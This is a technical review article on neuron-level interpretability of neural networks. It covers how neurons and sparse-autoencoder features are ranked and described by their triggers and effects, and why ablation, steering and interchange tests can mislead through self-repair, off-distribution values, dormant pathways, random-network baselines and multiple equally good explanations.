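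| Ranking | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| Wanda (weights and size of inputs) | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.4 million | 0.965 |
| LRP | 830 | 8.3 million | 0.913 |
| The two attribution rankings combined | 66 | 1.5 million | 0.945 |

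The rows with the lowest mean activation were important. A row with a small output can have a large effect, as the nearly silent unit did in the 36-unit network. Attribution did far better in all five models, though a perplexity of 66 still indicates serious damage. Llama averaged 39 per cent on eight standard tests after the rows lowest in the combined ranking were removed. With the simpler rankings it scored near 28 per cent, about the score expected from guessing.

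The last column is the rank correlation between scores calculated from 8 passages and from 128. Mean activation gave almost the same ranking both times, and LRP was the least stable method in the table. Finding the same neurons in a repeated search is therefore no evidence that the output depends on them. An unstable list, like those in the hallucination study, is a reason to doubt that the selection is unique.

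This experiment tests the label-based searches only indirectly, because mean activation measures how active a row is rather than how well it predicts anything, and perplexity reflects general language ability. Some of attribution's advantage also comes from choosing the right layers, a problem that complicated the studies of selectivity in image classifiers too. Eswar and colleagues removed rows at random, taking the same number from each layer as an attribution ranking had. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301, compared with 98 for the rows that method had chosen, so its choice of individual rows clearly mattered. With the counts from LRP, perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own rows. On this measure, LRP beat mean activation because of the layers it took rows from, and its choice of rows within those layers was worse than random.

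## Does describing a neuron by its effects close the gap?

Ranking neurons by estimated effect can find the ones that matter, but it doesn't describe those effects. The explanations in earlier sections were based on the inputs that activate a neuron, and they predicted its effects poorly. An obvious remedy is to base the description on the effects instead.

Triggers and effects can differ because a language-model neuron has two separate sets of weights. Its incoming weights determine when it fires. Its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates and that the model finally turns into a prediction:

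activation a = g(w_in · x)

contribution = a × w_out

Here x is the residual stream as it reaches the neuron, and g is a simple function. Training doesn't force the two lists of weights to relate to the same subject, so two neurons that activate on the same inputs could promote opposite words, such as "war" and "peace".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance. When they force its activation high, the model writes about war. A description based only on the activating text or only on the model's output would mislead. Together, the two suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

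The trigger also determines how much the effect changes the model's prediction. Suppose the feature adds 1 to the logit of "war". If the text is "The two supermarkets began a price" and "war" has a probability of 20 per cent, the probability rises to about 40 per cent. In a recipe where "war" has a probability of 0.01 per cent, the same addition raises the probability to just under 0.03 per cent.

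### Vocabulary projection and token change

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare descriptions based on top activations with two methods that start from the output. Vocabulary projection uses the feature's vector v, which for a neuron is its outgoing weights:

w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, w, gives every token a score. Without the rescaling, if v is (2, −1) and the rows for "war", "battle" and "peace" are (3, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 2), their scores are 6, 3 and −4, so the neuron promotes "war" and "battle" and suppresses "peace". A language model, GPT-4o mini, then writes a description based on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

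The other method, token change, runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each. It then clamps the feature at a high value, runs the passages again and averages the change in each token's logit over all positions. GPT-4o mini writes a description from the 20 tokens at each end of the list, ranked by average change.

Only token change intervenes on the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues classify vocabulary projection as correlational because it compares the neuron's weights with the weights for each token without running the model. It therefore predicts the neuron's direct effect, as if there were no layers between the neuron and the output. It doesn't account for later neurons that cancel the contribution, which may be why its descriptions predicted effects less well in early layers than in late ones.

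Vocabulary projection also overlooks effects on later words. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the correct next token. More than half the time, the largest contribution from the first layer came from a neuron at an earlier word position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that vocabulary projection needs about 140 times less computation than collecting top activations to describe every feature in the neuron layers of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, and that token change needs about 390 times less.

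### Results for neurons

The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, they gave the description to another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. They took the neuron's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average of these values was higher for the first five. A description unrelated to the neuron would pass about half the time.

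The output test was the steering test described earlier. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, picks the matching set of texts from three, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For each feature, the researchers used two positive and two negative clamping values, chosen to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed for 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 80 from each layer.

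| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top activations | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Top activations, best of many candidates | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Token change | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three kinds of data, one description | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| Three separate descriptions, joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Choi and colleagues selected the "best of many" descriptions for their simulation scores. These descriptions did best on the input test, and vocabulary projection did best on the output test. No combination beat the best single method on either test, but the joined descriptions came close on both.

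The output scores are low even for the best method. Suppose the judge recognises the right texts for a share q of the neurons and guesses on the rest. The score is then

score = q + (1 − q) / 3

A score of 36.9 per cent corresponds to a q of about 5 per cent, and 45.8 per cent to about 19 per cent. By this estimate, vocabulary projection more than triples the number of neurons whose effects the description identifies, but still leaves about four in five unidentified. Some of these failures may occur even if the description is correct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that neuron layers change the residual stream only gradually, so steering one neuron may not change the text recognisably.

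The test also favours output-based descriptions for reasons that have little to do with understanding the neuron. Token change lists the words that become more likely when the neuron is forced high, and the judge then looks for such words in text produced by forcing the same neuron high. Top activations have a similar advantage on the input test. A description could predict the effects of this steering well and still be wrong about the neuron's ordinary role, especially as clamping can push activations to values they rarely or never reach. The interchange test of Huang and colleagues would be a more independent check because it uses only activations that the neuron really takes.

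Relying on a language model as the judge seems a smaller problem. Three graduate students did the judge's task for 100 SAE features, and a statistical comparison supported using the model in their place. Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 SAE features. They preferred descriptions based on top activations for inputs and on vocabulary projection for outputs, which agreed with the automatic tests, though vocabulary projection did slightly worse on outputs than expected. Neither check covered neurons. Steering has weaker effects on them, so the resulting texts may be harder to judge.

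### Results for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Its designers hope that each feature will have a single meaning, which many neurons lack. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test.

| Source of the description | Llama 3.1 8B, neuron layers | GPT-2 small, neuron layers | GPT-2 small, residual stream |
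|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations | 56.4 / 49.6 | 39.7 / 34.0 | 44.4 / 44.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 42.8 |
| Token change | 25.4 / 53.1 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 25.4 / 43.4 |
| All three kinds of data, one description | 62.7 / 51.6 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 60.4 / 47.2 |
| Three separate descriptions, joined together | 39.1 / 55.5 | 24.4 / 37.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |

The input scores for SAE features aren't comparable with those for neurons. A feature is inactive on most text, so its activation may be zero on all ten test sentences. The two averages are then equal and the description fails, whereas an unrelated description of a neuron would often pass by luck.

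Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that output-based methods beat top activations on the output test for every model and type of feature. Their figures support this clearly for neurons but less clearly for some SAE features. In GPT-2's residual stream, all three methods scored within 1.3 points of one another, less than the margin of error. In Llama's residual stream, token change scored 72.0 per cent and top activations 71.8, while vocabulary projection scored only 64.2.

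Combining the sources helped more consistently. In GPT-2's residual stream, descriptions written from all three kinds of data passed the input test 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for top activations alone. In Llama's residual stream, the joined descriptions had the highest output score, 75.4 per cent, but they did worse on the input test than descriptions written from the mixed data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the format of the descriptions is responsible, since more detail helps a model write activating sentences, while a concise description is easier to match with steered text.

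The researchers also compared the descriptions from top activations and vocabulary projection for 100 SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the projection description was a more general version of the top-activation description, and for another 23 per cent the two described different aspects that made sense together, such as competitive business and war. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. For one feature, top activations suggested notable places, organisations and events, while the projection suggested self-reflection and purpose. Some descriptions must have passed by luck, but the analysis supports the view that a description can be right about a feature's triggers and leave out most of its effect.

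Output-based descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features are "dead", meaning that they never activate on the texts researchers have collected, so they have no top activations to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 dead features, using the output-based descriptions and the tokens behind them. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of the features activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9 per cent in neuron layers. One feature, which the projection linked to gaming, activated on a phrase about player agency and branching narratives. With so many attempts per feature, some successes might have come from trying many unusual prompts. Testing each feature on the same number of prompts built from unrelated tokens would show how many.

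### Features that are simpler to describe by their effects

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses the term "output feature" for a feature that causes an easily explained property of the model's output. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that triggers it has no simple description. It activates where the next words are likely to concern reputation, so predicting its activation from the text would require reproducing much of the model's own next-word computation. Its effect is easier to describe, because that only requires noticing a pattern in the words the model produces.

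They score such descriptions with a method called intervention scoring. If z is the description, the score is

S = mean[log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

Here p is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the description given the text. If p is 0.02 after ordinary text and 0.06 after steered text, the score for that pair is ln(0.06/0.02) = ln(3), or about 1.1. A vague description that fits all text equally well scores about zero. The researchers compare scores only at equal steering strength, because a very strong intervention can make the output trivially easy to describe.

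In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, and the descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. These controls make it unlikely that the scorer was giving high scores to any plausible description of any odd text.

The intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure how well a language model can use a description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activate the feature. So features whose triggers were harder to describe had a slight tendency to have effects that were easier to describe. But the fuzzing scores were for descriptions written from each feature's triggers, and the intervention scores were for separate descriptions written from its effects, so the correlation doesn't show that a good description of the triggers tends to be wrong about the effects.

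### Scoring triggers and effects together

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each description four scores, three of which concern inputs. Clarity is high if a language model can use the description to write text that strongly activates the feature. Responsiveness is high if, in natural text, passages containing the concept activate the feature more than other passages do. Purity falls if unrelated passages also produce high activations. One feature that responded to the phrase "under someone's belt" was described as "belt". The description scored low on clarity, because most sentences about belts would not activate the feature, but high on responsiveness and purity.

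The remaining score, faithfulness, measures whether changing the activation makes the concept appear more often in the model's text:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the researchers set the feature to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength they try. If R₀ is 10 per cent and R_max is 40 per cent, faithfulness is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.33. For neurons, the strengths include negative multiples of the natural activation, because a neuron may promote a concept when its activation is negative.

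Taking the best result from several steering strengths raises the score a little by chance, because some shares will randomly exceed R₀ even if the feature has no effect. Steering unrelated features and scoring their texts against the same description would correct for this, much as the two random features do in the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

Puri and colleagues used the framework to evaluate Choi and colleagues' descriptions of a random sample of neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores did only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and did worse on purity. Selecting descriptions by one input-based score therefore did not reliably improve even the other input-based scores.

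### Reading both sets of weights

*Circuit Insights* uses the same four scores to evaluate descriptions of transcoder features. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates a whole neuron layer, using more features than the layer has neurons, with each feature rarely active. Like a neuron, each feature has incoming weights that determine when it fires and outgoing weights that determine what it adds to the residual stream.

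One method in the study, WeightLens, uses both the incoming and outgoing weights of a feature. It compares the incoming weights with the vector for each input token, and with the outgoing weights of earlier features, to find likely triggers. It then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. It applies vocabulary projection to the outgoing weights, but has no similar check on the resulting tokens. WeightLens found validated triggers for 59 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 33 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the other features depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them.

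CircuitLens, developed for context-dependent features, traces which earlier words contributed to an activation and which of the next 15 generated tokens the feature influenced. One feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on "on" and certain verbs. Its activations make it look like a detector for a common preposition, but its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Because this effect extends over several words, a list of the most likely next tokens could miss part of it.

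However, adding information about outputs did not solve the problem of predicting effects. Faithfulness was low in nearly every layer for all the methods, though it rose in later layers. The researchers attribute the low scores to redundancy, since a single transcoder feature contributes little to the residual stream and other features can have much the same effect. If they are right, a feature may score low because its individual effect is small rather than because its description is wrong. They suggest that intervening on groups of features would give more trustworthy results.

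### Labelling and silencing groups of neurons

The ADAG system does this with neurons. It describes each neuron by two profiles, both calculated on the prompts under study:

attribution to input token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

contribution to output logit j = a × ∂yⱼ/∂a

Here xᵢ is the vector for input token i, a is the neuron's activation and yⱼ is the logit of output token j. The derivatives measure how much a small change in one quantity alters another. If a neuron's activation is 3 and the derivative of the "Austin" logit with respect to that activation is 0.5, the neuron's contribution to the logit is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Unlike vocabulary projection, this calculation includes the neuron's effects through later layers and on later words.

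The system clusters neurons with similar profiles. Language models then write candidate labels for each cluster's inputs and outputs, and the system keeps the labels that best predict the profiles. On eight clusters assembled by hand, the output labels had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real contributions, compared with 0.65 for labels by a human expert. The input labels scored 0.77, about the same as the expert's 0.78. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each label.

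Arora and colleagues then tested the labels by ablation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", grouped the neurons involved into 64 clusters, and zeroed the activations of one cluster at a time.

| Label of the silenced cluster | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None silenced | Austin, 96.5% |
| Capital city first token | Texas, 93.4% |
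| Dallas Texas | Austin, 52.7%; Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin, 98.4% |

The first two ablations changed the answer in ways that fit the labels. Without the "capital city" cluster, the model named the state instead of its capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, it gave Texas a much lower probability, and some of that probability moved to neighboring Oklahoma. Silencing the cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin", as predicted, but by only 1.9 points. In a separate experiment, silencing or amplifying clusters changed how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

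Most of the 64 clusters had little effect when silenced alone, so the table shows successes rather than typical results. Silencing random groups of the same size from the same layers would show how specific these changes are. The test is also not fully independent of the labels, because the contribution profiles behind them are already estimates of each neuron's effect on the answer. The ablations could still have contradicted those estimates, because the estimates assume that the effect of a small change can be scaled up to a large one.

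The labels were also written for one kind of question. A neuron in the "capital city" cluster may do something else in a poem or a computer program, where different neurons are active alongside it and later layers may use its contribution differently. Testing this would require keeping the label fixed while silencing the same neurons on other kinds of text.

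## When is the causal test itself misleading?

When a description and a causal test disagree, either may be wrong. When Arora and colleagues silenced the 64 clusters of neurons in the ADAG experiment one at a time, most of the clusters had little effect. Their labels may be wrong, or the clusters may matter in a way that silencing them one at a time can't reveal. A causal test can also mislead by producing an effect that the network never produces by itself.

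### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave factual prompts to a language model with 7 billion parameters and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token without passing through later layers. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, because the replacement removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

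Ablation can understate a layer's effect because later layers compensate for the loss. In examples from McGrath and colleagues, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. If the ablated layer normally adds 3 to the logit and later layers make up 2, the measured effect is only 1. Some late MLP layers normally lower the preferred token's logit, and they lowered it less when an attention layer's contribution fell. Dropout, which switches off parts of a model during training, can't explain this compensation because the developers didn't use it.

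Self-repair can hide the effect of removing a group of components as well as a single one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model produce the correct name, "Mary". The correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's, and removing all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads made up for the loss.

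To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main set S:

growth = effect of removing the candidate when S is absent − its effect when S is present

A backup with an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 1.3 without S has a growth of 1.2, while an irrelevant head has a growth of zero. Ranking heads by growth separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, causing similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so general damage doesn't explain the result. The method requires knowing the main set already, and Gong and colleagues tested it on attention heads, not neurons.

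Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until something fails, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that they are active all along and normally work against the answer. They tested neurons and other directions in four language models as the models judged statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a single neuron was responsible for much of the judgement. When the researchers replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, the model's total preference for the correct answers fell from 7.78 to 3.67.

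They then varied the strength of such a core neuron's signal, λ, and measured what a later neuron contributed to the correct answer:

contribution = own + γ × λ

λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core carries no information about truth, and −1 when its signal is reversed. Suppose a later neuron has an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −2, so that it contributes 0.5 − 2λ. Its contribution is −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 when the core signal is gone. The neuron follows the same linear function of λ throughout, although the rise of 2 could be mistaken for a backup switching on.

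Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues could test, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9 per cent of the range, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task. But the team studied only one task and chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, so 52 in 81 is not an estimate of how common such counterweights are.

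If compensating neurons are already active, researchers can look for them in the intact model, but they cannot distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component until another component fails. In either case, ablation correctly measures the effect of deleting a component, but it is misleading as a measure of what the component contributed beforehand.

### Every lesion of a small game-playing network

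Even removing every part of a network in turn may not reveal which parts matter. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested this on a 19-neuron network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had designed its connections. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

The researchers removed each neuron and each connection separately. They also estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings, which required removing parts in many combinations. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, but removing it by itself hardly changed the score. Yet removing the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than removing any other connection.

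| What the researchers removed | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| Neuron 0's connection to itself | Severe harm |
| The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 | Almost none |
| Both connections | Play recovered |
| Neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections | Almost none |

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and the agent takes whichever action has the most active output. Input neuron −4 excites neuron 0, while neuron 0's connection to itself inhibits it. Removing only the self-connection makes the agent choose "no action" too often, so it freezes. Removing the input from neuron −4 as well solves the problem, and so does removing neuron 0 entirely. Neuroscientists call recovery after a second injury a paradoxical lesion effect.

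Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. The single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed that the agent plays as well without it, but it would be a mistake to infer that the neuron doesn't matter at all. The Shapley value has the opposite weakness. Because it averages over many damaged networks, it can rank a neuron first even when deleting that neuron from the intact network does no harm. Neither measure identifies the brake, which the researchers found by recording activity during the lesions and tracing the connections.

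### Steering past redundancy

Some researchers avoid the problem of backups by adding a signal instead of removing one. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to study how Gemma 3 4B represents the Assistant, the characters it plays and the characters in its stories. They steered with these features rather than ablating them one at a time, for two reasons. An autoencoder often splits one underlying feature into several, so ablating one leaves the others. The model also reads the same information at several token positions, so it can recover at one position what the researcher removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed behaviour they already knew was tied to it.

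Steering in both directions can also reveal more than ablation. Some features made the text more literary when pushed up and made the model talk like an Assistant when pushed down. But Danilov and colleagues pushed each feature to twice its highest recorded activation in either direction, which they acknowledge takes the model outside its normal range.

### Values the network never produces

Ablation can also push activations outside their normal range. When Morcos and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of feature maps in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting the maps to their mean activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments. They warn that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably harm performance drastically, whatever the unit's role.

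This may be because many units in such networks are usually at zero, so setting hundreds of them to their means sends the next layer weak signals from all of them at once. In Li and Janson's results on GPT-2, however, zero was more damaging than the mean, so neither value is a safe default.

Ahmad and colleagues show how much the strength of an ablation can vary from one input to the next. Let a neuron output a on a statement and a′ on its partner. If m is the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a, then fixing the neuron at v gives the signal a strength of

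λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 2 / (−2) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it. On the false statement, the same ablation gives λ = 2, which doubles the signal for "false". If the two activations were 3 and 2.8, zeroing the neuron on the true statement would give λ = −29. Averaging these results would mix very different interventions that are all called ablation. Fixing each neuron at the midpoint of its two activations always gives λ = 0, but this requires matched pairs of inputs.

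Where matched pairs aren't available, researchers can repeat the test with several replacement values. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they ablated the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated effects and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on tasks in the same domain, such as two kinds of arithmetic, and by 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains, such as reasoning about people's feelings. The results were similar whether they replaced the neurons' activations with zero, the mean or activations from an altered version of the problem. Damage that affects every task equally wouldn't explain the difference between domains.

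### Routes that are normally closed

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, find that common interventions often move a model's activations away from those it produces on its own. They call this divergence harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways.

Suppose neurons P and Q always lie between 0 and 3 in normal use, and later layers compute P − Q and max(0, P + Q − 8). The second quantity is then always 0, because P + Q never exceeds 6. Raising P from 3 to 4 and Q from 1 to 2 takes P outside its usual range but leaves the two quantities at 2 and 0. Raising P to 7 and Q to 5 also leaves P − Q at 2, but the second quantity becomes 4. Anything that depends on the second quantity now changes, although that quantity plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour. Grant and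 colleagues make such misleading effects less likely by adding a loss to keep altered activations close to natural ones.

An intervention can make a network use a pathway that is normally inactive, even without large activations. Makelov and colleagues describe how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Researchers often swap activations along a direction that combines several neurons, rather than swapping a single neuron's activation. The problem arises when that direction includes both a disconnected part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary.

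A layer with three neurons, J, K and L, can show the mechanism. J and L are 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 when it doesn't, K is always 0, and the output is 2K + L. Because K never varies, only L changes the output. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives equal weight to J and K. The activations for a picture with a dog differ from those for a picture without one by (1, 0, 1), and the component of that difference along v is (½, ½, 0).

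| | J | K | L | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture without a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture with a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First picture, J swapped in from the second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First picture, K swapped in from the second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First picture, swapped along v | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

The last swap gives exactly the output that the description "v represents dogs" predicts, as it would for every such pair. But it did not change L, the only neuron the network uses, and it gave K a value that K never otherwise takes. Swapping J or K alone exposes the illusion. The risk is greatest when a program searches for a direction that produces the desired output, because an illusory direction can score as well as a real one.

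*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines the figures that Makelov and colleagues reported for a language model. Swapping along their illusory direction in one neuron layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole layer raised it by 8 per cent. A part having a much larger effect than the whole is a warning sign, but the absence of this sign doesn't rule out an illusion, because in the three-neuron case swapping along v has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole layer. Looking for unusually large edits doesn't help either, because a swap along a direction is never larger than the full difference between the two inputs.

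Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the claim that such swaps work through dormant pathways. One difficulty is that a pathway can be dormant on some inputs and active on others. If K became active on photographs of wolves, the route through K would be part of the network's ordinary behaviour, just not on the pictures tested. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls an intervention pernicious for a claim about the natural mechanism if the intervention's result depends on later computation that doesn't occur in natural runs with the same output. The same intervention may be fine for someone who only wants to control the output. The paper adds that nobody can observe this property directly in real models, so it proposes a benchmark.

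### Would a random network pass?

A test can also give a positive result because almost anything would pass it. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods of the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number. Similarly, testing all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL at the usual 5 per cent threshold would give about 15,000 positive results even if none of the neurons had any effect.

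Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, reproduced the problem in a version of BERT with random weights. They ran it on 300 film reviews and found several directions in its activations that correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the words in the review. The paper cites similar findings for sparse autoencoders and for causal methods, so intervening does not by itself rule out such false findings.

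As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights. A simple version of the test is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If the trained network beats all 19 random copies, p is 1/20, or 0.05. For probes, this kind of test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller, but Méloux and colleagues still call it a very low bar. A random network also can't do the task, so it can't be used in an interchange test that requires correct answers. Han and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, GPT-2, which has learned language but performs no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the division between language and other tasks, but not the separation among formal, physical and social reasoning. This makes it less likely that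 task wording alone produced the pattern in the larger models.

To test whether a particular neuron in a trained network is special, researchers need matched controls within that network, not random networks. Danilov and colleagues steered their model along 50 random directions in each of three layers, at strengths drawn from those of real features. They counted a direction as having an effect if it changed at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two of six groups. By this standard, 72 per cent of the random directions had an effect in the earliest layer, 60 per cent in the middle one and 40 per cent in the latest. A consistent change in the text is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a role of its own.

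How the text changed was more informative. Between 69 and 85 per cent of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across most of the groups, compared with 21 to 26 per cent of the real features. No random direction made the model talk like an Assistant. But in the two later layers, only about 2 and 1 per cent of the real features did so, and only 30 and 20 random directions passed, respectively. With so few, it would be unsurprising to find none even if random directions had this effect just as often.

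### Several explanations with perfect scores

Even if an intervention uses natural values, beats its controls and gives the predicted output every time, other explanations may do as well as the one being tested. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

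There is more than one way to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether at least one is off, then outputs true if both conditions hold. Another checks whether only A is on and whether only B is on, then outputs true if either condition holds.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
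| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate steps differ, so the two algorithms imply different descriptions of the neurons that carry them out. Méloux and colleagues tried every way of assigning the steps to groups of neurons and tested each with interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with 159 assignments in total reaching an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. They also searched starting from the network instead of the algorithms, and found 85 different parts that each computed XOR without error when the rest of the network was missing.

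A network with two inputs leaves unusually little to test, and a richer task would rule out more explanations. But a larger network also has far more groups of neurons to try, so there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict and control behaviour, without requiring that only one be right. Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence. It helps to look for an intervention on which the surviving explanations make different predictions.

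### What each result licenses

If silencing a "dog neuron" changes nothing, the researcher can conclude only that the network gives the same answers on the tested pictures when the neuron is held at the chosen value. To conclude that the network doesn't use the neuron, the researcher has to show that the test could have detected an effect. One way is to check that the test detects an effect when a neuron already known to matter is silenced. The researcher should also measure results for dogs separately, since overall accuracy can hide the loss of one class, and then silence the neuron again after removing the parts of the network likely to compensate for it. If a large effect appears only then, the "dog neuron" description may have been right and the first test misleading.

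If setting a neuron to a high activation makes the network answer "dog", a researcher can conclude that the neuron can produce that answer. Showing that the network uses the neuron to recognise dogs requires more evidence. The effect should appear at activations the neuron reaches without intervention, and it should be larger than the effect of matched neurons, including those whose activity closely tracks this neuron's. It should also be the specific change that the description predicted, and later layers should behave as they do on real pictures of dogs. A description that passes all these checks is well supported on the inputs tested, though another description may pass them too.
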